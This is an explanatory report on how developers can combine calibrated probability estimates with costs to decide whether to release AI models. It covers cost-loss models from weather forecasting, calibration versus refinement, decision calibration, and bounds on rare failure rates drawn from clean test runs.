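# Calibrated Risk Estimates and Release Decisions for Rare Catastrophic AI Failures

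## How a probability and a cost combine into a release decision

An AI developer that has trained a model must decide whether to release it to people outside the company. Most releases bring benefits, since customers use the model to write software, look things up and do dull work. But a release can also do harm, and in the worst case the harm could be far larger than anything the developer or its customers stood to gain. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain, has a standard procedure for such choices. The developer first estimates the probability of the harm. It then calculates, from the benefits and losses alone, the probability above which the expected harm of release would outweigh the expected benefit. If the estimate is below that threshold, the developer releases the model.

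Meteorologists developed the two-step procedure for people who use weather forecasts, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it directly to AI models. Developers mostly set capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards or a halt. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes this as the current best practice among the leading companies. But a capability threshold stands in for a judgement about risk, and the two-step procedure sets out what that judgement would have to contain.

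### The terms

A probability estimate is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely an event is, such as a forecaster's 0.3 for rain tomorrow. Tomorrow's weather cannot show whether that number was right, since 0.3 is compatible with both rain and sunshine, so checking a forecaster requires many forecasts. The usual check is for calibration, which means that events given probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. If it rained on 30 of the 100 days for which the forecaster gave 0.3, those forecasts were calibrated.

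Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful for decisions. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who gives a 0.3 probability of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. That forecaster lacks refinement, which is how well a forecast separates high-risk cases from low-risk ones. Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, describes a hypothetical forecaster for the same climate who is just as well calibrated but gives 0 on 29 percent of days, 1 on 2 percent of days and something in between on the rest. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) states formally that calibration is strictly weaker than knowing the true probability for each case given everything observable about it.

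In a release decision, a catastrophe is a rare event that the released model causes or enables, with a loss far greater than the benefit of the release. An example is an epidemic started by people who could not have made the pathogen without the model's help.

A wrong decision is a choice with a worse expected value than an available alternative. Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. It is calculated from the true risks and costs, not from how events turned out. Someone who overtakes on a blind bend has made a wrong decision even if no car is coming. A developer that releases a model on good grounds and then has very bad luck has not made a wrong decision, however large the damage.

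### The cost table and the break-even probability

The developer can release the model or withhold it, and the model either would or would not cause a catastrophe if released, which gives four outcomes. Let B be the benefit of a harmless release and L the net loss in a catastrophe, both measured relative to withholding the model.

| | No catastrophe would follow release | A catastrophe would follow release |
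|---|---|---|
| Release | gain B | lose L |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row has two zeros because withholding is the baseline and an unreleased model produces neither B nor L, whatever it would have done if released. L is a net figure, with any good the model does before or alongside the catastrophe already subtracted.

Write p for the probability that a catastrophe would follow. Release then has an expected value of (1 − p) × B − p × L, and withholding has an expected value of 0. Release is the better choice when

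(1 − p) × B > p × L.

Adding p × B to both sides gives B > p × (B + L), and dividing by B + L gives the rule:

release when p < B / (B + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, at which releasing and withholding have equal expected value.

Suppose a harmless release is worth $1 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. These figures are illustrative; nobody has measured either for a real model. The release breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is 1/1001, or about 0.001. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, the release has an expected value of roughly $900 million and the developer should go ahead. At 1 in 1,000, the release has an expected loss of $1 million, and at 1 in 100, the expected loss is about $9 billion.

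In the one-in-a-hundred case, releasing is the wrong decision even though it would go well 99 times out of 100. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives an everyday example of a bank that can be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost far more than annoying a customer.

Only the ratio of L to B matters. Multiplying both by ten leaves the break-even probability unchanged, which is why Elkan says that a table of this kind has only one degree of freedom for making the decision. When L is much larger than B, the break-even probability is close to B/L, so an analyst who puts the loss at $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion gets a break-even probability ten times lower. Informed people disagree about L by more than a factor of ten.

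Under Kaur's odds version of the rule, a developer deploys a model if the odds that it is unsafe are at most one divided by the loss ratio. The loss ratio is the cost of deploying an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. If it is 1,000, the maximum odds are 1 to 1,000, or a probability of 1/1,001. Kaur uses the probability that the model is unsafe, which differs from the probability of a catastrophe because an unsafe model may never cause one. The rule works with either probability, provided that the costs refer to the same event.

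Another mistake is to measure outcomes against inconsistent baselines. Elkan found this in a well-known dataset of German loan applicants, whose published cost table assigned the bank a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for rejecting someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. But the bank earns nothing from a rejected applicant whether or not they would have repaid, so the two entries for rejection should be equal. If both are set to zero, a repaid loan gains the bank 1 and a default loses it 5. Four customers, one for each combination of decision and outcome, then leave the bank 4 worse off, while four who borrow and repay leave it 4 better off. The difference is 8, but the published table gives 6. The table still gives the correct cut-off, a default probability of one in six. A developer can make a similar mistake that also changes the cut-off, by entering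 a gain of B for releasing a harmless model and a loss of B for withholding one. This counts the same billion dollars twice and raises the break-even probability in the example from about 0.001 to about 0.002.

### Why the estimate and the costs stay apart

The formula B / (B + L) does not depend on p, and people can estimate p carefully without knowing B or L. One group can therefore estimate p while another calculates B / (B + L), which was the attraction of the method from early on.

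The rule for combining a probability with a cost comes from what meteorologists call the cost-loss model. The user of a forecast can pay for protection against bad weather or risk a larger loss. The user should pay when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. If protection costs a tenth of the loss, as in an example from Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!*, the user should pay when the probability is above 0.1. In Roulston and Smith's version of the fable, in *The boy who cried wolf*, villagers who run up the hill lose the same amount of work whether or not there is a wolf, and villagers who stay put lose nothing unless there is one. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the model to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström on weather warnings. Wilks adds that Thompson and Gringorten each arrived at the version with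 probabilities in 1950, Gringorten while arguing that the forecaster and the decision-maker should keep to separate roles.

A release decision has the same structure, with withholding as the protection. Compared with a harmless release, which is the best outcome, withholding forgoes the benefit B, and a catastrophe forgoes B and also causes a loss L. The forecasters' ratio, which divides the first shortfall by the second, becomes B / (B + L).

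One probability forecast can serve people whose cost-loss ratios differ widely. Richardson collects estimates from the literature: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. If each faces a 0.1 probability of damaging weather, the raisin grower and the orchardist should protect their crops and the road crew should not grit, so no single yes-or-no forecast could have led all three to the right decision.

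In a hypothetical example from Wilks, a forecaster keeps the probabilities private and announces "adverse weather" whenever they reach 0.5. A user whose protection costs a tenth of the loss would pay an average of 11.8 percent of the loss per day by following the announcements, and 10 percent by ignoring them and protecting every day. With access to the probabilities and a cut-off of 0.1, the user would pay 7.1 percent. The announcements leave this user worse off than no forecast at all, because the forecaster has in effect made the decision without knowing the user's costs. An evaluator who reports only that a model "passed" its safety tests puts readers in the same position, because the result depends on a cut-off that suits some ratios of costs and not others.

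Machine learning later arrived at the same separation between estimating probabilities and making decisions. A standard classifier, which sorts cases into classes such as "fraud" and "legitimate", in effect picks whichever class has a probability above 0.5. To account for unequal costs, practitioners commonly changed the proportion of each class in the training data, which built the costs into the model. Elkan argued that this has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods, and that it is better to train on the data as they are, obtain probabilities, and compute the decisions afterwards. *Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a textbook chapter, explains that a card issuer can then use one fraud model and flag a $5,000 payment at a far lower probability of fraud than a $5 one. The costs may also be unknown until the model is used. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach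 and Ferri, 2018) compares two models over a range of possible costs. With a fixed cut-off at 0.5, their average losses were 0.510 and 0.375. Adjusting the cut-off to the costs reduced these losses to 0.328 and 0.231 without changing either model.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) also applies the model to AI outputs, where the choice is between releasing an answer and sending it for review. If the answer has a 0.30 probability of being faulty, review is the right choice if it costs 0.20 of the loss from a faulty answer, but not if it costs 0.40. The model assumes that users can treat the stated probability as correct. A theorem in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) shows that every payoff-maximising user can do so if the probability is calibrated.

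### What the method assumes

The method assumes that the estimate of p is trustworthy, that B and L are known, that there is a single decision-maker, and that the
choice is isolated. Rarity alone makes the first assumption harder to satisfy in any field, and all four are harder to satisfy in AI release decisions.

Rain forecasters can trust their probabilities because they can check them so often; Wilks cites an analysis of American rain forecasts with samples of around 12,000 from half a year. No comparable record exists for AI catastrophes, and Ziosi and colleagues note that the lack of historical data hinders any estimate of the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Testing before release only partly makes up for this. On Kaur's figures, a model that produces a harmful output on one prompt in a thousand has a 59 percent chance of producing none in 520 independent test prompts,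 and a harmful output is far less serious than a catastrophe. Data are scarcest near the probability at which the better action changes, where *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) points out that good calibration is essential. For a release with a break-even probability of 0.001, forecasters would need to distinguish a risk of one in five hundred from one in two thousand. Because of difficulties like these, *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, even though it considers direct limits on risk more principled.

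The method requires both costs. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives an example in which an event has probability 0.30, acting costs 20 if the event does not occur, and holding back costs 80 if it does. Acting has an expected cost of 0.70 × 20 = 14 and holding back has one of 0.30 × 80 = 24, so acting is better. If either the 20 or the 80 is missing, the correct response is that the information is insufficient. A developer weighing a release has at best a rough idea of B, from projected sales and guesses about what customers will do with the model, and a much rougher idea of L.

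The formula also assumes that B and L fall on the same party. The developer collects much of the benefit, while most of the loss in a catastrophe would fall on people who had no say in the release. Suppose the developer keeps the whole $1 billion but can lose at most $50 billion before it goes bankrupt. Its break-even probability is then 1/51, or about 0.02, roughly twenty times the figure for society as a whole. Aviation deals with this problem by leaving the choice to a regulator. Ziosi and colleagues note that the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents in the United States. Other parties also affect p. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats the release of a frontier model as a game between defenders, who use it to repair software vulnerabilities, and adversaries, who use it to exploit them. It compares a public release with one that gives defenders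 the model first and leaves adversaries a generation behind, and finds that welfare depends on the gap in capability between the two sides, not on how capable the model is. The probability of harm therefore depends partly on how the developer chooses to release the model.

A developer has more options than releasing a model to the public or withholding it. It can publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download; sell access through a public interface; or admit only vetted customers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives each option a multiplier for the harm it adds, with public access set at 1, restricted access below 1 and open weights possibly above it. The developer can still use the expected-value calculation by running it for every option. Suppose that public release in the running example carries a catastrophe probability of 0.002, for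 an expected loss of about $1 billion, and that limiting access to vetted customers would halve the benefit and cut the probability to a tenth of that. The restricted release is then worth about $300 million. A developer that compared only public release with withholding would have wrongly withheld the model.

A release decision also affects later decisions. Wilks gives the example of builders deciding whether to pour concrete when it might rain. If rain ruins the concrete, they must clear it away and try again. A developer can likewise hold a model back for a month, add safeguards, test again and then release it, and withholding it today is worth more than zero if waiting makes a safer release possible. The rule's justification also assumes repeated decisions. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits Thompson and Brier with showing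 in 1955 that the rule minimises expense over a long run of similar decisions. Carter adds that an operator with limited capital, who fears an early string of losses, would do better to protect more often than the rule requires. Richardson allows for this by replacing money with utility, a measure of how much each outcome matters to the user. Users who dread the large loss then act at a lower probability than the ratio of costs alone would suggest. How much lower depends on the user, and weather forecasting offers no precedent for a loss that would leave nobody able to make further decisions.

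## How a calibrated forecast can still give the wrong decision

A calibrated estimate guarantees less about decisions than it seems to. A developer that relies on the guarantee can release models it should have withheld, which costs hundreds of billions of dollars in the example below.

### What calibration guarantees

Suppose a decision-maker receives a calibrated forecast for each of many cases, knows the payoff for every combination of action and outcome, and knows nothing else about the cases. On average, this person can do no better than to act as if each forecast were the true probability. This is the full form of the theorem mentioned earlier from *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*.

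1. Sort the cases into groups that share the same forecast. Someone who sees only the forecast can't tell the cases in a group apart, so a decision rule amounts to picking one action for each group. (Choosing at random between two actions only yields an average of their payoffs.)
2. Take the group with forecast q. Because the forecasts are calibrated, the event happens in a fraction q of these cases.
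3. An action that pays u if the event happens and v if it doesn't therefore pays q × u + (1 − q) × v on average in this group. The decision-maker arrives at the same figure by treating q as the true probability, so the action that looks best is the best one for the group.
4. The choice in one group has no effect on the payoff in another, so picking the best action in every group gives the highest total.

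Conversely, if everyone can safely take a forecast at face value, whatever they stand to lose by acting or not acting, it must be calibrated. Suppose the event happens in 30 percent of the cases where the forecast is 0.2. Someone who should act only when the probability is above 0.25 would hold back in all of those cases, when they should have acted.

The proof doesn't require the forecast to be close to the true probability of each case. The fraction q is an average over a group, and individual cases can be far above or below it. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) therefore limit the claim to policies that use the observations only through the forecast. Someone who can also see a model's test results can choose from other policies, one of which may do much better. Two calibrated forecasters can even give different chances of rain for the same day,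 such as 60 percent and 30 percent, because they group days differently.

### A thousand releases

In the running example, a harmless release is worth $1 billion, a catastrophe costs $1 trillion and the break-even probability is about 0.001. Suppose a developer considers 1,000 such releases, and a forecaster gives each a 0.0005 probability of catastrophe. In truth, 995 of the models carry no risk and the other five each carry a 10 percent risk. The expected number of catastrophes is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, or 0.0005 per release, so the forecast is calibrated. It is also below the break-even probability, so the developer releases all 1,000 models.

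| Policy | Models released | Expected catastrophes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release every model | 1,000 | 0.5 | $499.5 billion |
| Withhold every model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Withhold only the five risky models | 995 | 0 | $995 billion |

Each risky release has an expected value of 0.9 × $1 billion − 0.1 × $1,000 billion, or −$99.1 billion, so withholding all five would have been worth $495.5 billion more in expectation. The developer made the right decision on the other 995 models, but it may never discover its five mistakes, because there is a 59 percent chance that none of those five models causes a catastrophe.

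This example doesn't contradict the theorem. A developer that sees 1,000 identical forecasts can only treat the models alike, and releasing them all is much better than withholding them all. The forecast lacks refinement, since it doesn't separate the risky models from the harmless ones at all. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick, 2024) sets out the standard result that a forecaster's expected loss, under any scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, is the sum of a calibration error and a refinement error. Here the calibration error is zero and the refinement error is as large as it can be for a calibrated forecast, because the forecaster gives the average rate every time, like the one who forecasts a 0.3 probability of rain every day.

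Even a crude test for risky models would have recovered most of the shortfall. Suppose the test flags 50 of the models, including all five risky ones. Although 90 percent of the flags are false alarms, the flagged models have an average risk of 0.01, ten times the break-even probability. Withholding all 50 leaves 950 harmless releases worth $950 billion, which recovers 91 percent of the shortfall. The test would remain worth using until it flagged about 500 models.

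An unrefined forecast can also make a developer too cautious. If 20 of the 1,000 models carried a 10 percent risk and the rest carried none, a forecast of 0.2 percent for every model would be calibrated. The developer would then withhold all of them and give up the $980 billion from releasing the harmless ones.

A miscalibrated forecaster might have served the developer better in either case. Suppose that, in the original example, a second forecaster gives 0.0001 to each harmless model and 0.5 to each of the five risky ones. Both estimates are wrong, and the second is five times too high, but a developer that acted on them would make the right decision all 1,000 times. For this developer, then, the perfectly calibrated forecaster is not the better choice. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) asks whether deploying a perfectly calibrated predictor is always better than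 deploying a miscalibrated one, and calls the answer far from obvious.

### What miscalibration costs

The second forecaster's errors were harmless because they left the forecasts on the right side of the break-even probability. Errors that put a forecast on the wrong side do harm, so the loss from trusting a miscalibrated forecast depends on the decision. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) uses this loss to measure calibration. For a given decision, the loss is how much higher a user's average payoff would be if they replaced each forecast value with the frequency at which the event followed it. The Calibration Decision Loss is the largest such loss over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. It is zero if the forecast is perfectly calibrated and positive otherwise.

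The more familiar measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. In Hu and Wu's example, a forecaster gives a 0.4 chance of rain on half the days and 0.6 on the rest, and it rains on 20 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second. The expected calibration error is 0.2. But someone who carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.5 loses nothing, because correcting 0.4 to 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.8 would not change what they do. Someone who carries one whenever the chance is above 0.3 does lose, because they carry it on the days with a forecast of 0.4, when the corrected chance of 0.2 is below their threshold. Calibration Decision Loss measures the loss to whichever user loses most.

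The limits of 0 and 1 on the payoffs are only a normalisation, and multiplying every payoff by a constant multiplies the Calibration Decision Loss by the same constant. A small normalised loss can therefore be large in dollars when a possible catastrophe widens the range of payoffs. In the release decision, payoffs run from a loss of $1,000 billion to a gain of $1 billion, a range of $1,001 billion. On this scale, a Calibration Decision Loss of 0.001 allows a loss of up to about $1 billion per release, which is the entire benefit of a harmless release.

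Such losses can occur in ordinary circumstances. Suppose the forecaster gives every model a 0.0005 probability of catastrophe, but the true frequency among releases is 0.002. The developer releases every model at an expected loss of $1.002 billion each, when withholding them would have lost nothing. The expected calibration error is only 0.0015. If the forecaster had instead given 0.6 when the true frequency was 0.8, the error would be more than a hundred times larger, but the developer would lose nothing because it would withhold the model at either probability.

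Calibration Decision Loss is at least the square of the expected calibration error and at most twice that error. Where it falls between these limits depends largely on how the forecasts are spread out. If they range evenly from 0 to 1 and are all slightly too high, only the few just above a user's cut-off lead to a wrong action, and the loss is roughly the square of the error. If they cluster around one value, a user with a cut-off nearby can take the wrong action nearly every time, and the loss is of the same order as the error. Estimates of catastrophic risk will mostly cluster near zero, which is also where the break-even probability lies, so a developer can expect a loss near the upper limit.

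A forecast can be very close to calibrated and still lead to the wrong decision every time. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) describes a forecaster who gives a 50.01 percent chance of rain on half the days, which all stay dry, and 49.99 percent on the other half, when it always rains. Moving each forecast by 0.01 percentage points would produce a constant 50 percent, which is perfectly calibrated, so some measures popular in machine learning rate this forecaster as almost perfect. But a person who takes an umbrella when the forecast is above 50 percent carries it on every dry day and gets wet on every rainy day.

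The same thing can happen around a break-even probability of 0.001. Suppose ten models out of 1,000 carry a 10 percent risk, and a forecaster gives 0.00099 to those ten and 0.00101 to the 990 harmless ones. Every forecast is within 0.00001 of the calibrated forecast of 0.001 for all models, yet the developer gets every decision wrong. Hartline and colleagues show that if forecasts are within an average distance ε of calibrated ones, adding random noise to them reduces the Calibration Decision Loss to the order of the square root of ε. No method that corrects each forecast separately can improve on that order in general. The square root of 0.00001 is about 0.003, or about $3 billion per release in the running example, so this result offers little reassurance.

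For the original 1,000 releases with a forecast of 0.0005, the Calibration Decision Loss is zero because the forecast values are already correct on average. The measure counts only what a user could recover by correcting those values, so it excludes the missing $495.5 billion.

### Calibrating for particular decisions

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* that full calibration becomes impractical as a forecast covers more outcomes, because the number of possible forecasts can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes and each forecast would need its own check. A forecast covering ten kinds of harm, any of which may or may not occur, already has 1,024 possible outcomes, while a developer deciding on a release may have only three or four options.

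Their alternative, decision calibration, takes a chosen set of decision rules and loss functions (how bad each outcome of a decision is for the user). It requires that the average loss a user would calculate from the forecast equals the average loss the user actually incurs. Users whose loss functions are in the set then do at least as well by taking the forecast at face value as by following any other rule in the set, and they know in advance what their average loss will be. Zhao and colleagues also devised a way to adjust an existing predictor until it meets this condition for all decisions with a limited number of actions. In tests on images of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this method led to better decisions than existing recalibration methods.

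For a single event and a single cut-off, Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025) prove in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* that forecasts that are right on average overall meet the requirement if they are also right on average among the cases below the cut-off and among those above it. A developer with a break-even probability of 0.001 doesn't need to know whether a forecast of 0.3 should have been 0.6, because both are above the cut-off.

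The forecast for the 1,000 releases passes this test too. The developer would use the figure of 0.0005 to predict a total value of $499.5 billion, which equals the true expected value of releasing everything. The prediction doesn't show that another policy was worth almost twice as much. Zhao and colleagues caution that their condition applies to averages over a population and doesn't guarantee anything about individual decisions. The condition also doesn't cover rules that use anything beyond the forecast.

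Derr and colleagues prove that the same calibrated forecast can help some users far more than others, even when their tasks are equally hard without it. The following numbers fit their construction. Storms occur on 100 of 300 days. Anna loses $1 by taking precautions on a calm day and $9 by being unprepared for a storm, while Ben loses $8 and $2 respectively. If they know only the average storm rate, Anna should take precautions every day and Ben never should, and each loses $200 over the 300 days.

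Now a forecaster gives a probability of 1 on 50 of the stormy days and 0.2 on the remaining 250 days, 50 of which are also stormy. The forecast is calibrated, since 50 is a fifth of 250. Anna's cut-off is 0.1, so she still takes precautions every day and loses $200, as she did before. Ben's cut-off is 0.8, so he takes precautions only on the 50 days when a storm is certain, which halves his losses to $100. Derr and colleagues acknowledge that their forecaster is unrealistic because it has access to the outcomes, but the example shows that calibration doesn't make a forecast equally useful to everyone.

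A developer that bankruptcy shields from most of the loss has a break-even probability of about 0.02, while society's is 0.001. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives most models a 0.01 probability of catastrophe and a few models 0.1, with an average below 0.02. The forecast helps the developer, which would otherwise have released every model and can now hold back the riskier few. It doesn't change the best decision for society, which is to release none of them, because even a 0.01 probability is above society's break-even point.

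### Forecast skill and decision skill in weather forecasting

Differences of this kind also appear in real forecasts. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* compares two systems that predict European weather up to 15 days ahead. One is the operational system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere. The other is ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model trained on past weather. Each system produced sets of 50 forecasts for dates throughout 2021, and the spread of each set served as its probability forecast. The researchers scored both systems on standard measures of forecast quality and on three simulated decisions about protecting crops from frost, protecting people from heat, and promising wind power to the grid.

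In the frost task, a farmer chooses whether to protect a crop that dies below some temperature. The researchers varied this temperature from −4°C to 4°C, along with the cost of a missed frost relative to unnecessary protection. For each forecast, they found the action with the lower expected cost, then used the actual temperature to work out what that action actually cost. They recorded the actual cost and the gap between it and the expected cost, which is a measure of decision calibration.

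At 15 days ahead, the two systems forecast temperature about equally well by the standard measures, but neither was better for farmers in general. For hardy crops that die only in severe cold, the machine-learning model's cost gap was up to 19 percent smaller than the physical model's, and the farmer's actual costs were up to 15 percent lower. For crops sensitive to mild cold, the machine-learning model's gap was up to 15 percent larger, and the farmer's costs were up to 11 percent higher.

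The heat task gave similar results. Standard scores were again close, but at 10 days ahead and for high temperature thresholds, the machine-learning model had a cost gap up to 18 percent smaller and costs up to 9 percent lower. In the wind task the differences were small. The researchers suspect this is because a wind operator's decision, like the standard scores, depends on the whole range of wind speeds, whereas the frost and heat decisions depend on a narrow band of temperatures.

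The researchers could find no published cost functions for weather decisions, so they invented plausible ones. They also judged each system against a different record of the actual weather, which might explain some of the differences. They checked whether the differences arose because a forecast that ran consistently too warm or too cold happened to suit some users' costs. They found no consistent bias at the longer lead times, and the differences remained when the cost function weighted both kinds of mistake equally.

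A release decision is closer to the frost and heat tasks than to the wind task because it depends on a narrow range of probabilities around the break-even point. Similar overall scores would therefore give a developer little reason to think two methods of estimating catastrophic risk equally good for that decision. To compare the methods as the weather researchers did, the developer would need a cost function and a record of outcomes.

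### Whether the fault lies in the information

A natural defence of the two-step method is that the forecaster in the example of the 1,000 releases did not know which five models were dangerous, so releasing everything was the best policy given the available information. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) makes a similar argument against writers who think that calibration means little. Among predictors that separate cases equally well, it notes, the calibrated ones lead to better decisions. On this view, the developer needs better information but can keep its decision rule.

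This succeeds as a defence of the rule. The five wrong decisions were wrong because of the true risks, and no other rule based on the same forecasts would have avoided them at an acceptable cost. By the same method, a developer in this position should be willing to spend up to $495.5 billion, or about $500 million per model, on tests that would reliably identify those five models.

But the developer would have to know that something was missing, and it can't learn this by checking its calibration. Suppose that all 1,000 models carried a risk of 0.0005 each. Releasing them all would then be the right decision. The chance of seeing no catastrophe would be 61 percent, compared with 59 percent when five models carry all the risk, so the developer could hardly distinguish the two situations even with a complete record of the outcomes.

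Often the developer has the information but has left it out of the forecast. For example, it might have alarming test results for one model and a general forecast that has proved calibrated across all its releases. The theorem gives no reason to prefer the general forecast, because it applies only to people who have no other information. Also, a forecast that is calibrated across all the models a developer trains may not be calibrated for the ones it selects for release.

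*Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) shows that a decision rule using several calibrated forecasts together can beat every rule that uses only one of them. Suppose that two forecasters each give 0.0006 to 500 of the models and 0.0004 to the other 500. They agree on only 200 models, 100 at each value. Three of the five risky models are among the 100 that both forecasters put at 0.0006, and the other two are among the 100 that both put at 0.0004. Both forecasters are calibrated, and a developer that relied on only one of them would release every model. A developer that had both forecasts, and knew that all the risky models were among those on which the forecasters agree, would withhold those 200 and release the other 800, for an expected value of $800 billion.

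The developer can't work this out from calibration alone. Both forecasters would be just as well calibrated if one risky model were among the 100 that both put at 0.0006 and the other four were split evenly between the two groups on which they disagree. The 100 models that both put at 0.0004 would then be harmless, and withholding them would be a mistake. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* handles this ambiguity by judging each decision rule on the worst case consistent with the forecasters' calibration.

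Multicalibration, a stricter standard that *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* describes, would catch some of these failures. It requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many overlapping subgroups as well as overall. A forecast of disease risk, for example, would have to be right on average for patients with a particular medical history, even if they were too few to affect the overall figures. If only the five dangerous models could, say, design pathogens, and the forecaster had to be calibrated within that group, a forecast of 0.0005 would fail and one of 0.1 would pass. But someone has to think of the group in advance and then find out how often its members cause catastrophes. With only five models and a 59 percent chance that none of them causes one, their track record would help little.

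## Estimating how often a model will fail when failures are rare

There is no record of AI catastrophes to count, but a developer can measure how often a model fails in smaller ways, such as by giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. The misbehaviour rate is the fraction of the model's outputs or tasks that show a given unwanted behaviour. This rate is only a first step towards a probability of catastrophe, since most misbehaviour does little harm. It is also hard to measure for rare behaviours, because users hold far more conversations with a model than any developer can test. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT alone.

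### What a clean test run shows

The most direct method is to test the model on n independently chosen conversations and count the failures. For a rare behaviour the count is often zero. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np) when p is small. This is 5 percent when np is about 3. A rate above 3/n would therefore produce at least one failure in more than 95 percent of test runs, so if a run has no failures, 3/n is a 95 percent upper bound on the rate.

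The upper bound on the failure rate is often higher than a count of zero suggests. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. The bound is then 3/2,800, or about 0.1 percent, which allows up to about a million failures in a billion runs. One million conversations without a failure would lower the bound to three in a million, which still allows up to about 3,000 failures in a billion.

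In the running example, a release breaks even at a 0.001 probability of catastrophe. If any one of a billion conversations could cause the catastrophe, the rate per conversation would have to stay below about one in a trillion. To show this by testing alone, a developer would need three trillion tests without a failure.

The bound doesn't show how likely any particular rate is. For that, an evaluator needs a prior, meaning a set of beliefs about the rate before testing. Take an evaluator who starts out thinking every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, the chance that the next m conversations are free of failures after n clean tests is

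(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

When m equals n, this chance is about one half. After a million clean tests, the chance of no failures in the next billion uses is about 1 in 1,000.

Littlewood and Strigini made a similar argument about software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Aircraft makers were then starting to use computers to operate flight controls, with a target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no feasible amount of testing without failures could make an evaluator confident that a system met such a target unless the evaluator was already very confident before testing.

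The table compares three evaluators who all see the same million clean tests.

| Belief about the failure rate before testing | Chance of a failure-free billion before testing | The same chance after a million clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every rate is equally likely | 1 in a billion | 0.1% |
| 50% that it is zero; otherwise every rate is equally likely | 50% | 99.9999% |
| 50% that it is zero; otherwise it is 1 in 10 million | 50% | 52% |

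The second and third evaluators start with the same confidence. The second becomes much more confident after the tests, because nearly all the non-zero failure rates this evaluator considered plausible would have caused a failure within a million tests. The third's confidence hardly changes, because a model with a failure rate of 1 in 10 million passes a million tests 90 percent of the time. The test results can't show which of the three evaluators started with the right prior. Each has to justify it on other grounds, such as the record of similar models or an understanding of why the failure would occur.

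### From one conversation to a whole deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the term aggregate risk for the probability of at least one failure across many queries. If query i has a probability p_i of producing a failure, the chance that no query does so is the product of all the terms (1 − p_i). The aggregate risk is therefore

1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n).

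If a million queries each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent. The expected number of failures is one, but sometimes there are several and often there are none.

Multiplying the terms is correct only if the failures are independent, which they are when each answer is a separate random draw from an unchanged model and the evaluator knows every p_i. In practice the evaluator doesn't know every p_i, and copies of one model share causes of failure. The copies have the same weights, so a trick that works on one usually works on the rest, and users can share it within hours. A faulty update to a search tool affects every conversation in which the model uses that tool.

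Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model has a shared flaw. If it does, each conversation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, and otherwise none can fail. The average failure rate is still one in a million, so the expected number of failures in a million conversations is still one. But the chance of at least one failure is only 0.1 percent, and if the flaw exists there will be about 1,000 failures. An evaluator who put the average rate into the formula would overstate the chance of any failure more than 600-fold and would treat 1,000 failures as practically impossible. That mistake is worst for harms that need many failures at once, such as thousands of copies of an agent deleting data on the same day.

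### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

An evaluator can learn more from a query the model passes by asking it again. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a sampled response shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000, the elicitation probability is 0.001, though a single test would almost certainly record a pass. Much of the risk after release comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and their method forecasts how much the highest probabilities will rise as the number of queries grows.

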